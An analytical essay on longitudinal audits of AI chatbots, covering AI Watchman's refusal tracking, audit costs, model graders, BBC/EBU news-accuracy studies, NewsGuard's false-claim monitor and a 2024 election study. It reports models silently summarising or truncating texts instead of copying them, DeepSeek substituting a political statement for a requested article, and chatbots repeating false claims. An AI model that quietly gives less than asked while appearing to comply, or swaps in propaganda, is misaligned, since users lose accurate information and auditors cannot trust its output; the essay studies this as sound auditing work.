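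Even after repeating a prompt many times, an auditor must recognise refusals to count them. In February 2025, before the regular rounds began, Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia's text about Taiwan, and it refused in English, Chinese, French and Spanish, but not in Russian. When they tried again in April, it instead produced a text describing Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman's rules count only the February response as a refusal, so the refusal rate would have fallen even though DeepSeek still had not repeated the article.

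The researchers call this a non-explicit refusal, a response that fails to do what the user asked without saying so. Models did this by summarising an article, removing parts of it, pointing the user to other sources, or agreeing to repeat the text and stopping partway through. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, also warns that refusals take many forms and may confuse users.

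AI Watchman's refusal rates exclude non-explicit refusals. The team developed classifiers to find them, but left these classifiers out of the regular system because they required people to read hundreds of responses. This omission probably affects comparisons between languages. When DeepSeek did not refuse, it was more likely to summarise the text in Chinese than in English, so its similar refusal rates of 2.7% and 2.5% may understate the difference in how often users got the article.

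The wording of explicit refusals also changed between models, so the researchers needed an almost entirely new list of phrases to detect refusals by GPT-5. GPT-4.1's list did not include "I'm not able to repeat" or GPT-5's error message, for instance, so a program still using that list would have missed those refusals and reported a lower refusal rate.

Both problems complicate what looks like one of AI Watchman's clearest findings, that GPT-5 refused 1.2% of entries and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. Dai and colleagues think this confirms OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less often. But length was the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and only 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, GPT-4.1's rate is about 1.2% (or about 1.6%, using its rate from the last round) and GPT-5's is about 1.1%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to be that GPT-5 rarely refuses texts because of their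 length.

It is less clear whether GPT-5 repeated those texts. The list of length-related phrases has nearly 40 entries for GPT-4.1 but four for GPT-5, so the program may have missed some of GPT-5's complaints. A response that begins to repeat a long article and stops halfway would not count as a refusal. A change of form would explain the whole difference between the two models only if GPT-5 gave about 100 more non-explicit refusals per round than GPT-4.1. The researchers do not report how many either model gave, so this remains possible.

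There may be an easier way to find such cases than reading the responses. The correct output is the article itself, so a program could calculate how much of the article each response reproduces. A summary or an unfinished copy would score low, however politely the model worded it. Someone would still have to choose a cut-off and check why a copy was incomplete, but the method would not need a new list of phrases for every model.

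OpenAI has deliberately encouraged this change in form. It has begun training its models to give what it calls safe completions, which help with a request as far as its policies allow instead of rejecting it outright. Dai and colleagues argue that these are often summaries that obscure violence, atrocities and other sensitive details. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, refers to categories of harmful instructions that require "refusal or safe completion". A model that switches from refusals to safe completions can follow OpenAI's policy both times, but AI Watchman would record a fall in refusals. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the user needed, since a summary may be enough for someone who wants the main points of an article but not for someone who wants the text itself.

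### Did politics cause the changes?

Dai and colleagues point out that both shifts coincided with political events. Ceasefire negotiations between Israel and Hamas were in the news in late August, and on 3 September Texas legislators passed a bill allowing private individuals to sue people who distribute abortion medication. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have adjusted its moderation in response, but say they can only speculate and that non-determinism or other system updates could explain the results. Their abstract states, less cautiously, that AI Watchman can detect unannounced changes in company policy.

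The details of the abortion case do not fit the Texas explanation very well. GPT-5's round is dated 2 September, the day before the bill passed, and AI Watchman dates responses by when a batch finished, so some of the refusals may be several days older. OpenAI could still have reacted to the debate rather than the vote. But the three pages that GPT-4.1 refused were "History of abortion", "Abortion" and "Abortion in the United States", not "Medical abortion", the page closest to the subject of the bill.

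Metaxa and Engler report that GPT-5's refusal rate also returned to its previous level a week later. A policy change could explain this only if it was very brief and ended just after the bill passed. We would expect a return to zero if the two refusals were due to chance.

GPT-5 generated a different explanation, that the pages contained "potentially dangerous procedural details" and "detailed medical instructions or dosages". That sounds more like a medical safety rule than a response to legislation. This explanation isn't good evidence of the cause, however, because a model's stated reason is also generated text. Dai and colleagues found that the models applied their stated reasons inconsistently. For example, GPT-5 declined to repeat some articles on the grounds that it could not verify recent events, but repeated many others about equally recent events.

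The main difficulty with a policy explanation for Israel is that refusals increased only in GPT-4.1, not in GPT-5 or the moderation endpoint. OpenAI would have to have restricted an older model while leaving its newest one alone. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have been testing a policy on one model. Such a restriction would also have gone against OpenAI's public position. In its February 2025 announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company committed itself to "intellectual freedom" and said the new document covered every reason for which it intended its models to refuse. An unannounced policy remains possible, but the evidence does not favour one over chance or a technical update.

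Dai and colleagues posted their paper as a preprint on 24 September 2025, about three weeks after the abortion result. The manuscript is labelled "submitted to ACM" (the Association for Computing Machinery), but as of January 2026 its entry listed no journal, conference or revised version. In August 2026, Metaxa and Engler still described AI Watchman as running every week, but the only results they gave from it were those on Israel and abortion from summer 2025.

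## What each round of AI Watchman cost in money, time and expertise

AI Watchman could have given much stronger evidence about abortion and Israel if it had sent each page many times in every round. Dai and colleagues published their API costs to help future auditors plan, and the figures go some way towards explaining why it didn't. A run of the prompts took about 18.8 million tokens of input and a similar order of magnitude of output. The first column below gives the fees they report, and the others multiply them by 52 and 26 rounds:

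| System | One round | Weekly for a year | Every two weeks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, English and Chinese | $10 | $520 | $260 |
| GPT-4.1 | $55 | $2,860 | $1,430 |
| GPT-5 | $150 to $210 | $7,800 to $10,920 | $3,900 to $5,460 |
| Total | $215 to $275 | $11,180 to $14,300 | $5,590 to $7,150 |

The team estimates a yearly cost of $11,180 to $14,300, assuming weekly rounds. But a round took about ten days, so weekly rounds would have overlapped, and the providers' rate limits may not have allowed that. The estimate for rounds every two weeks matches how often the system actually ran. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, so it adds nothing to either total.

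These totals include discounts. The researchers used OpenAI's batch service, which charges half the normal price for slower answers, and sent prompts to DeepSeek only between 16:30 and 00:30 UTC, when it charged less. At OpenAI's normal prices, the GPT models would have cost $410 to $530 per round instead of $205 to $265.

Repeating each prompt would add far more to the cost than running rounds more often. Dai and colleagues warn that repeating prompts to measure variation could multiply the bill by a hundred, which would bring weekly monitoring to between $1.1 million and $1.4 million a year. With 20 attempts per page, in the middle of the range that Metaxa and Engler recommend, a round every two weeks would cost about $112,000 to $143,000 a year. That schedule might also be impossible to run, because if rate limits are why a round takes ten days, a round with 20 attempts at every page would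 take 200 days.

An auditor could repeat only some of the requests. The team's 400 extra requests about abortion and skilled workers were about a tenth as many as in an ordinary round. If the team had chosen 100 pages in advance and sent each one 20 times per round, alongside the single pass through the rest, that would have added about 2,000 requests to a round of 3,774 entries, or roughly $115 to $145 at the average cost per request. It would also have provided the July and August baseline that the abortion result lacked, if the relevant pages were among the 100.

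### What the GPT-4.1 bill implies about its answers

The fees also allow a rough estimate of how much text the models produced. OpenAI's *Pricing*, from September 2026, lists GPT-4.1 batch prices of $1 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens. If OpenAI charged the same in summer 2025, and if 18.8 million tokens is the input for one model (which fits the length of the articles), GPT-4.1's input cost about $19 per round. The other $36 would have paid for about 9 million output tokens.

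That is only half the expected output, since a model that copied every article in full would produce about as many tokens as it received. The round would then have cost $94 instead of $55. Explicit refusals can't explain the difference. There were fewer than 200 per complete round, so the refused articles would have had to average about 50,000 tokens each, ten times the overall average. GPT-4.1 therefore probably summarised or cut short a large share of the text without refusing, and AI Watchman's refusal rate does not count these cases.

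This is a calculation from rounded figures, and I would not put much weight on the exact proportion.

The calculation is easy to improve, however, because providers report the number of output tokens with each response. An auditor who saved those counts could see at no extra cost which articles a model had failed to copy in full.

The same method does not work for GPT-5. At its batch prices of $0.625 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the bill corresponds to between 28 and 40 million output tokens, more than a complete copy would need. GPT-5 reasons before it answers and OpenAI charges for that reasoning as output, which is probably why a round cost about three times as much as with GPT-4.1 even though the input was cheaper.

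### The same round at 2026 prices

The next table estimates the cost of one round in English with newer models. The prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Pricing* and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, all dated between September and December 2026. They include batch discounts for OpenAI and Anthropic and off-peak rates for DeepSeek. Every estimate assumes 18.8 million input tokens, although each company divides text into tokens slightly differently. One column assumes a full copy of every article without any reasoning, and the other assumes 40 million output tokens, as in GPT-5's most expensive rounds.

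| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Full copy, no reasoning | 40 million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $4 / $20 | $451 | $875 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $4 / $20 | $451 | $875 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $1 / $5 | $113 | $219 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $0.66 / $1.98 | $50 | $92 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.22 / $0.66 | $17 | $31 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.05 / $0.25 | $6 | $11 |

Testing Astra, Fable and V4-Pro every two weeks, with V4-Pro in two languages, would cost about $26,000 to $50,000 a year. Replacing them with Sol, Haiku and V4-Flash would cut this to between $4,000 and $7,600. But an auditor studying what the public sees has to test the models the public uses, even if they cost more.

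Prices can also change during a series. DeepSeek (2026) introduced peak and off-peak rates on 16 August. An undated DeepSeek product page lists V4-Pro at $0.435 for input and $0.87 for output, which appear to be the earlier prices. At those rates, the English round in the table would have cost about $25. It now costs $50 off-peak and $99 at peak times, so a budget drawn up in July would pay for at most half the planned rounds.

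Limiting the length of responses could save much more than a discount. Output accounts for five-sixths of Fable's $451 cost because the prompt asks for a copy of a whole article. Dai and colleagues found explicit refusals by reading the first three sentences of each response, so an auditor studying only these refusals could stop each response after 200 tokens. For a model that does not reason first, this would reduce the cost to about $90.

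Repeated attempts would then also be cheap. Anthropic charges a fortieth of Fable's normal input price for text it has recently stored, and the batch discount also applies. Twenty short attempts at every article would cost about $430 if the stored copy were available each time, less than one full round. But Anthropic stores the text for only five minutes or an hour, so the attempts would have to run close together and would miss variation between days. The auditor would also learn nothing about responses that begin as a faithful copy and stop halfway.

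### Reading the first round by hand

API fees do not include the researchers' time. Some of their work was needed only once. One author, for example, checked the 4,210 search results for relevance, discussing difficult cases with the others. For each of ten topics whose searches had gone badly, the team collected 30 candidate pages and picked ten by hand.

Each new model also requires researchers to read its first round of responses and compile lists of its refusal phrases. The researchers do not report how long this took. At ten seconds per response, reading the responses for 3,121 pages would take almost nine hours for each model and language. Paying a research assistant $30 an hour to do this would cost about $260, more than the API fees for a round of GPT-5.

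The pace of new releases has since made this problem larger. Between late September and late November 2026, OpenAI added five general-purpose models to its price list: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. An auditor following all five would have needed more than a week of full-time reading before publishing any refusal rates.

Identifying non-explicit refusals takes even longer, and Dai and colleagues decided that the benefit was too limited to justify adding classifiers for them to the regular system. This was a reasonable choice for a small team, but it meant that the system did not measure the kind of refusal they considered most worrying.

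### Why Chinese needed a Chinese speaker

One author is a native Chinese speaker. An author fluent in both languages spot-checked Microsoft's translations, confirming for example that names and technical terms had been preserved. The team also needed someone who could recognise a refusal in Chinese. Its list of Chinese refusal phrases for DeepSeek includes one that means simply "I understand you". Someone working from a dictionary would be unlikely to include this phrase, since it contains no apology or negative. Only someone who had read the responses would know that DeepSeek used it when declining.

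Even the prompt is hard to translate. The Chinese version, *gen wo shuo*, can mean "say after me", but in everyday speech it often means "tell me". This ambiguity may partly explain why DeepSeek summarised articles more often in Chinese than in English. The researchers could have tested this by trying a more explicit wording on a few hundred pages.

The form of DeepSeek's refusals also differed by language. It returned error codes in Chinese, while in English it sometimes declined in a sentence and was more likely to give a reason. Recognising a substituted answer, such as the text calling Taiwan an inalienable part of China, takes political knowledge as well as fluency.

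Each added language would need a translation of all 3,121 pages, someone to check it, a tested prompt, a new phrase list for every model, and its own API budget. AI Watchman ran the GPT models only in English, and adding Chinese would have raised the cost of a round by roughly $205 to $265, nearly doubling it. If none of the researchers speaks the language, finding a qualified person who will still be available when the next model comes out may be harder than paying the fees.

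### Can another model read the answers?

A language model can grade responses in many languages without a list of phrases, but it is hard to know whether its grades are right. If Claude Haiku 5.5 received each article with the audited model's response, it could classify the response as a copy, an incomplete copy, a summary or a refusal. Even if every response were a full copy, this would take about 38 million input tokens per round, costing about $2.

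Dai and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on WildGuard, an open tool for detecting harmful content and refusals, as evidence that open-source refusal detectors performed much worse than proprietary models. A more recent survey, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, covers the related task of labelling abusive text. It describes work by Zhang (2025) in which some models consistently labelled too little text as abusive across datasets and prompts, while others, including GPT-3.5, consistently labelled too much. The survey also describes a more encouraging result from Horych (2025), who had three models vote on whether news text was biased. Classifiers trained on the resulting 48,330 labels did about as well as, or better than, classifiers trained on expert labels.

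The models in Zhang's study are several generations old, and current ones are probably much better graders. Recognising a refusal to copy a known text is also easier than judging abuse, and much easier than judging whether an answer about the news is accurate, which some auditors rely on journalists to do. But refusals are rare, so a grader needs a very low false-alarm rate.

Suppose a model refuses 1.2% of the 3,774 entries in a round, or about 45. A grader that catches 95% of refusals and wrongly flags 1% of other responses would report 43 real refusals and 37 false ones, a refusal rate of 2.1%. If the grader's provider then improved it so that it wrongly flagged only 0.2%, the reported rate would drop to 1.3% even though the audited model had not changed. That drop would be larger than many of the changes an auditor hopes to find.

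A constant grader bias does less damage to a longitudinal audit than a changing one, because it affects every round in much the same way. An auditor can keep the grader constant by using an open-weight model, or can save every response and regrade the whole archive whenever the grader changes. At Haiku's price, regrading a year of two-weekly rounds would cost about $50 per audited model. Neither solution helps if the audited model starts refusing in a way that the grader handles badly.

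Someone therefore still has to check a sample of grades for each new model. With a refusal rate of 1.2%, 200 randomly chosen responses would include only two or three refusals, too few to estimate how many the grader misses. Finding 100 by random sampling would mean reading more than 8,000 responses. It would be quicker to read mainly responses that are much shorter than the article, with a small random sample of the rest. Graders can do most of the reading, but people still have to do the part that needs the most expertise. Similarly, according to the abuse-detection survey, automation "often shifts rather than eliminates the need for human judgment".

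### Paying for the second year

Running AI Watchman every two weeks cost $5,590 to $7,150 a year in fees, much less than employing even a part-time researcher. Those fees alone do not fully support Dai and colleagues' view that cost is a significant barrier, which they blame on the shortage of lasting funding for this kind of work. The larger expense is keeping someone available to repair the software, read the first round from each new model and investigate unexpected results.

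Research grants are poorly suited to long-term monitoring. A grant normally pays for a project with an end date, and researchers can show that they have finished by publishing a paper. Monitoring has no natural end, and much of its value comes later, when the record is long enough to tell a real change from ordinary variation. Finding no change in the second year would be useful to the public but difficult to publish. Monitoring is also hard to budget for, since nobody applying for a grant in 2025 could have known which models they would need to test in late 2026 or what those models would cost.

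Dai and colleagues suggest new models of funding, institutional support or collaboration between research groups, but do not develop any of them. Collaboration would save the most money where groups need the same data. Ten teams that each want to study refusals could share one set of responses, and speakers of different languages could each maintain a phrase list. Someone would still have to run the system. An institution such as a university library or a public agency could do that more reliably than a project team, because its staff and budget do not depend on the next paper.

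Providers could also give auditors free access, as OpenAI already does for its moderation endpoint, so that auditors could afford to repeat prompts. But a company could withdraw the access after an unwelcome result. It would also know which accounts belonged to auditors and could treat their requests differently. To detect this, an auditor with free access would also need to pay for some ordinary requests and check that the answers matched.

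## News audits graded by journalists

AI Watchman could compare each answer with the article it had sent, but no such text exists for a question like why the US bombed Yemen. Someone who knows the subject has to read the answer, follow its links and decide whether it is accurate and fair. The BBC has completed two rounds of such checks. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources, ran one almost every month for over a year, largely because its analysts have much less to check in each answer.

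### The BBC's two rounds

In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news, such as "What caused the Valencia floods?" Journalists graded the answers in their own areas of expertise without knowing which assistant had produced them. The journalist grading an answer had often written one of the articles it cited. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, impartiality, context, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising (adding a judgement that the source does not contain) and the overall treatment of BBC content. On each criterion an answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues, and 51% of answers had at least one significant issue.

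The BBC published these results in February 2025 and promised to repeat the study. It did so with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the results appeared that October in EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Almost everything except the four assistants had changed:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | December 2024 | May and June 2025 |
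| Participants | BBC | 22 organisations, 18 countries, 14 languages |
| Questions | 100 | 30 shared, plus optional local ones |
| Versions | Mostly paid | Free |
| Journalists | 45 | 271 |
| Answers graded | 362 | 2,709 shared, 353 local |
| Criteria | 7 | 5 |
| Answers with a significant issue | 51% | 45% (BBC only: 37%) |

The second round dropped the marks for impartiality and overall treatment. Significant issues were most common in sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, mainly because its sources were missing or did not support what it wrote.

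### Did the assistants improve?

Only the BBC took part in both rounds, so the EBU and BBC do not treat the fall from 51% to 45% as an improvement. They compare the BBC's own answers instead, where the rate fell from 51% to 37%. They call this a sign of improvement but acknowledge that the method had changed.

The BBC reports reviewing 362 answers in the first round, but the sample was probably smaller. Its rating tables add up to only 323, which equals 84 questions put to four assistants, minus the 13 refusals. The other 39 may be second gradings of the same answers, which the BBC would have needed to test whether its journalists agreed.

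If every answer is independent, the 14-point fall is more than three standard errors. But all four assistants answered the same questions and tended to struggle with the same ones. If they had always succeeded or failed together, the effective sample sizes would be 84 and about 60 questions, and the fall would be 1.7 standard errors. The true figure is somewhere between the two, so chance is not the most likely explanation.

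A change in the questions is a more serious possibility. The BBC chose its first set to reflect a wish to understand a topic in depth, not just to look up a fact. The second set included "Who is the Pope?" and "Where is Elon Musk from?", and the organisers had to settle it earlier, so it was less likely to cover fast-moving stories. Journalists across all the organisations found significant issues other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. If a third of a test's questions had a 45% error rate and were replaced by questions with a 12% error rate, the overall rate would fall by 11 percentage points without any change in the assistants.

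The new checking procedure may also have lowered the rate. In the second round, project teams reviewed every significant issue to check that it was well evidenced and correctly classified. Apart from a check on sourcing, they describe no search for problems that the journalists had missed. Such a review removes more issues than it adds, and the BBC mentions no similar review in the first round. The switch to free versions probably raised the rate, since companies usually keep their best models for paying customers.

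Comparisons between assistants are more reliable, because easier questions should have helped all four. Gemini's rate of significant accuracy issues fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. Gemini also refused 12 questions in the first round and none of the BBC's questions in the second, so it cannot have improved by avoiding difficult subjects. The evidence that Gemini caught up with the others on accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that assistants in general improved.

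### How much do the journalists agree?

The BBC ran a small test of agreement in the first round, using a measure called Krippendorff's alpha. It compares how often graders disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The BBC reports "moderate agreement" without giving a figure. Researchers often use that label for values between about 0.4 and 0.6. If two journalists each found significant issues in half the answers, they would disagree on half of all the answers by chance, so an alpha of 0.5 would mean that they disagreed on a quarter.

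Disagreement of this kind makes any single grade unreliable, but much of it averages out over hundreds of answers. If the journalists grade more strictly or leniently in one round than in another, averaging won't remove the difference, and it can look like a change in the assistants. The same can happen with model graders.

The EBU and BBC did not publish a figure for how closely the journalists' grading agreed in the second round, although they gave the journalists videos, written guidance and examples of each grade. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across the 23 sets of grades (Finland's broadcaster, Yle, produced two sets, one in Finnish and one in Swedish). If the true rate were 45% in every set of about 118 answers, chance alone would put nearly all the sets between 36% and 54%. The rest of the spread could come from the assistants' weakness in some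 languages, the sources available or the journalists' standards, and the study was not designed to separate these.

Two additions would have helped. The four organisations that worked in English could have swapped 20 answers each. The BBC had the text of its December 2024 answers and could have mixed some in with the new ones for its journalists to grade. Journalists in the second round already had instructions to judge each answer by the facts on the date the assistant gave it, so including old answers would have been fair.

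### Ten false claims a month

NewsGuard started its monitor in July 2024. Each round uses ten false claims circulating online, taken from a catalogue the company maintains. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* sets out three prompts for each claim. The "innocent user" prompt asks neutrally about the claim, the "leading" prompt assumes it is true and asks for more detail, and the "malign actor" prompt tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. With ten or eleven chatbots, each round produces 300 or 330 answers.

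Analysts sort the answers into three groups. A debunk correctly refutes the claim or identifies it as misinformation. A non-response is a refusal to answer or a statement that the model lacks information. Answers in the third group repeat the claim, either confidently or with only a warning to be careful.

The following results come from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*, Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025), and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The debunk rates for both Augusts are 100% minus the other two rates.

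| Round | Repeated the claim | Declined | Debunked |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard based its headline on the two Augusts, between which the rate of repeated claims nearly doubled. Comparing the two Julys would have shown the rate falling by a third.

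### Fewer refusals and more falsehoods

A chatbot that declines to answer cannot repeat a falsehood, so one that starts answering every prompt will repeat more falsehoods even if it is no worse at telling true from false. In August 2024, the chatbots answered 69% of the prompts and repeated the false claim in response to 18% of all prompts, which is 26% of their answers. If they had answered every prompt with the same error rate, the share of prompts on which they repeated the claim would have risen from 18% to 26%. Answering more therefore accounts for about 8 of the 17 points by which the rate rose.

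The other 9 points need a different explanation. The prompts that chatbots used to decline may have been the hardest ones, or the claims in August 2025 may have been more convincing.

NewsGuard blames web search for chatbots repeating false news claims. Older chatbots often declined to answer questions about recent events because their training data ended too early. Chatbots that can search find sources, but in the first days of a story those sources may be false reports or propaganda sites built to attract chatbots. In June 2025, for example, a rumour spread that a Chinese cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran during the country's war with Israel. Six days later, six of the 11 chatbots repeated it as fact, according to Talbot and Olson. The Telegraph had also reported the rumour, so limiting searches to established newspapers would not have excluded it.

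This account is plausible, and the refusals recorded by the BBC fell over a similar period. But NewsGuard's monitor does not compare the same chatbots with search on and off, which would show how much of the increase search caused.

Whether the chatbots got worse also depends on how refusals are counted. NewsGuard's usual "fail rate" includes both refusals and repeated false claims, and it fell from 49% to 35% between the two Augusts. The press release, NewsGuard (2025), has the subheading "average fail rate doubles" but reports this fall further down. Users received more correct debunks, more falsehoods and fewer refusals. This change could be worse for someone who would have checked elsewhere after a refusal.

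### A new test every month

The rate of repeated claims went from 28% to 20% to 35% within three months in 2025. The chatbots probably did not improve and then deteriorate so quickly. Each round has 300 or more answers but only ten claims, so one claim can affect many answers. If chatbots repeated the cargo plane story in six out of 11 cases for every type of prompt, replacing it with a claim that they all recognised as false would lower that month's rate by about five percentage points. Talbot and Olson attribute June's poor result to that month's breaking news.

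The fall in refusals is much more convincing because it is larger and steadier than any change in the other columns. Refusals dropped from around 30% in the summer of 2024 to 12%, then 5%, and reached 0% a year later.

If NewsGuard reused the same ten claims, the results would improve every month even if the chatbots' judgement stayed the same, because fact-checkers publish corrections and chatbots find them. It would be better to test 30 new claims with one prompt each, rotating the three prompt types. Analysts would grade the same number of answers, but a single unusual claim would have a third of the influence on the results.

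Critics have also objected that leading and malign prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that real users have assumptions and agendas too. That justifies including such prompts, but they make up two-thirds of the test, so the 35% is not the rate at which a neutral user would encounter falsehoods. Malign prompts also test whether a chatbot will help with propaganda, which is separate from whether it knows the truth. Separate monthly rates for the three prompt types would show which behaviour had changed.

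Outside researchers have difficulty checking the results. NewsGuard acknowledges that repeating an audit weeks later will probably give different answers, because both the news coverage and the chatbots will have changed. It offers researchers newer claims and prompts on request. They can use these to run a similar test, but they would need the saved answers to check the original grades. NewsGuard's description of its method also includes no measure of agreement between analysts.

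In August 2026, NPR and two NewsGuard researchers asked chatbots 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did surprisingly well. The claims first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so many had been public for months. The result is encouraging for people who ask about older propaganda, but it is not evidence that the monitor's 35% has since fallen.

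### From monthly to quarterly

NewsGuard lists 13 editions of the monitor in the 14 months from July 2024 to August 2025. The next edition, for January 2026, was renamed NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) and found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard then tested the same number of chatbots in May. The company's list gives no reason for the longer gaps between editions, but NewsGuard remained interested in AI. It published several other audits in the meantime and now has a monthly newsletter, NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing*, with results on particular topics.

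NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the results. It sells AI companies data for training their models and blocking false claims, and also offers them private testing. The monitor draws its questions from the same data, so a customer who used it would have many of the correct answers in advance. Poor results for the industry also help NewsGuard advertise. It promoted the launch of its own AI answer service by stating that, after more than a year of monthly reviews, leading models spread false claims "on average 35% of the time". That figure was for August 2025 alone, and the rates in the other four rounds in the table were all lower.

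None of this shows that the analysts graded unfairly. NewsGuard's business may also be why the monitor has lasted, because its staff already track and refute false claims for paying customers. An academic team would need a grant to do that work.

### What the journalists' time buys

Expert graders can find errors in answers that contain only true statements. In the second BBC round, ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Both numbers were in its source, but researchers had studied only 29 of the events in detail, so the correct comparison was 25 out of 29. A program that looked for the figures in the source would have passed the answer. In an answer to Radio France about Elon Musk, Gemini quoted a satirical programme as if it were news, a mistake that a journalist at the station would recognise at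 once. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, also describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement.

Journalists told the EBU and BBC that grading a single answer could take several hours. Even at an average of one hour, the 3,062 answers in the second round would have taken one person about 21 months of full-time work. Repeating that every month would require about 20 full-time journalists, with experience in 14 languages between them. At the $30 an hour used above for a research assistant, grading one round would cost about $92,000, far more than AI Watchman's API fees for a year.

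NewsGuard can work faster because it does most of its research before the round. Once an analyst has established that no Chinese cargo plane flew to Iran, analysts can use that finding to grade 33 answers from 11 chatbots. At five minutes each, grading 330 answers would take less than 28 hours. But the analysts only check how an answer treats one known falsehood. If a chatbot correctly debunked the cargo plane story and then invented a quotation from the airline, the three grading categories would not record the invented quotation.

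Grading by journalists also delays publication. Journalists graded the second-round answers in June and July, according to the accompanying toolkit from the EBU and BBC, and the results appeared in October. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in the free version of ChatGPT.

Preparing the audit takes time and the broadcasters' cooperation. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their websites and had to lift those blocks while they collected answers. An outside researcher could not repeat the study under the same conditions without their help.

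The BBC suggested in its first report that regular evaluations might be better left to a regulator or research institute. In October 2025 the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue "on a rolling basis", but no third round seems to have followed. When the EBU called for new AI rules in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has since begun its own series of reports on chatbots with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

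Software could do some of the journalists' work. The EBU and BBC already searched for "http" to find answers without links, and a program could also check whether quoted words appear on the cited page. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. Running these checks every week would cost little and could reveal when an assistant's behaviour changed. Journalists could then grade a smaller sample once or twice a year, with an extra round when the automatic results changed sharply. This would still miss an assistant that became worse at explaining the news but continued to pass the link and quotation checks.

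## Tracking political answers during and after the 2024 US election

Journalists in the second BBC round judged each answer by the facts on the date the assistant gave it. During an election campaign those facts can change from day to day, so an auditor who sees a new answer has to work out whether the model or the campaign changed. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) designed the audit in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* with this problem in mind. They put a fixed set of questions to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024, a week after the vote. The answers are public on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, and Fortune (2025) reports a total of 16 million.

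The team wrote 573 questions about the election and sent each one in 22 forms, once as written and 21 times with an added phrase such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". Another 32 questions on maths, medicine and general knowledge came from existing tests, for a total of 12,638 prompts. The team sent most of them daily but, to save money, sent the 32 general questions and 113 questions about the models' own policies only once a week.

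Eight of the models had no internet access: four from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. A ninth, from Perplexity, searched the web by itself. The last three were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro again, connected to a program that could search Google so the team could compare each with and without search. Fees came to about $44,800, of which OpenAI and Google covered $11,300 with research credits.

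### A changed campaign or a changed model

One of the daily questions was "Which US presidential candidate do voters believe will handle the economy the best?" Shortly before 15 September, Gemini with search replied that it was too early to say, but that recent polls favoured Harris. Over the next few days, its answers varied between a clear lead for Harris and an even split. The answers may have varied because voters changed their minds, Google returned different articles, or Google changed Gemini.

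To tell these apart, the team also asked about the importance of the economy as a political issue "prior to 2024". Nothing that happens in a campaign can change the right answer to that question, so it works as a control. The table shows what an auditor would expect to see in each case:

| What changed | Candidates question, with search | Candidates question, without search | Control question, without search |
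|---|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | New answer | Same | Same |
| Search results | New answer | Same | Same |
| The model | New answer | New answer | Usually a new answer |

Gemini's answers were more consistent without search. On many dates it cited a poll in which 40% of voters preferred an unnamed Democratic candidate on the economy and 35% a Republican. This suggests that the model itself had not changed, but the first two rows of the table are identical, so the comparison cannot separate a change in opinion from a change in search results. To separate them, an auditor needs a copy of the pages the model read. The team saved Google's results for each of its questions, but the models wrote their own search queries. The team also ran each search from one of five states, chosen at random every day, so the results could change even when there was no news.

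The 32 general questions are a second kind of control. If a provider tightens its rules on elections, answers about the economy before 2024 might change while answers to maths problems stay the same. If both change, the provider has probably altered the whole model.

Control questions can also miss changes in a model. Around 24 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet without search began to answer questions about the campaign differently, but its answers to the control questions did not change in this way. An auditor relying only on the control questions to detect model changes would have attributed the shift to the news, which this model could not access. Stable control answers are therefore weaker evidence that a model stayed the same, although a changed answer is good evidence that it changed.

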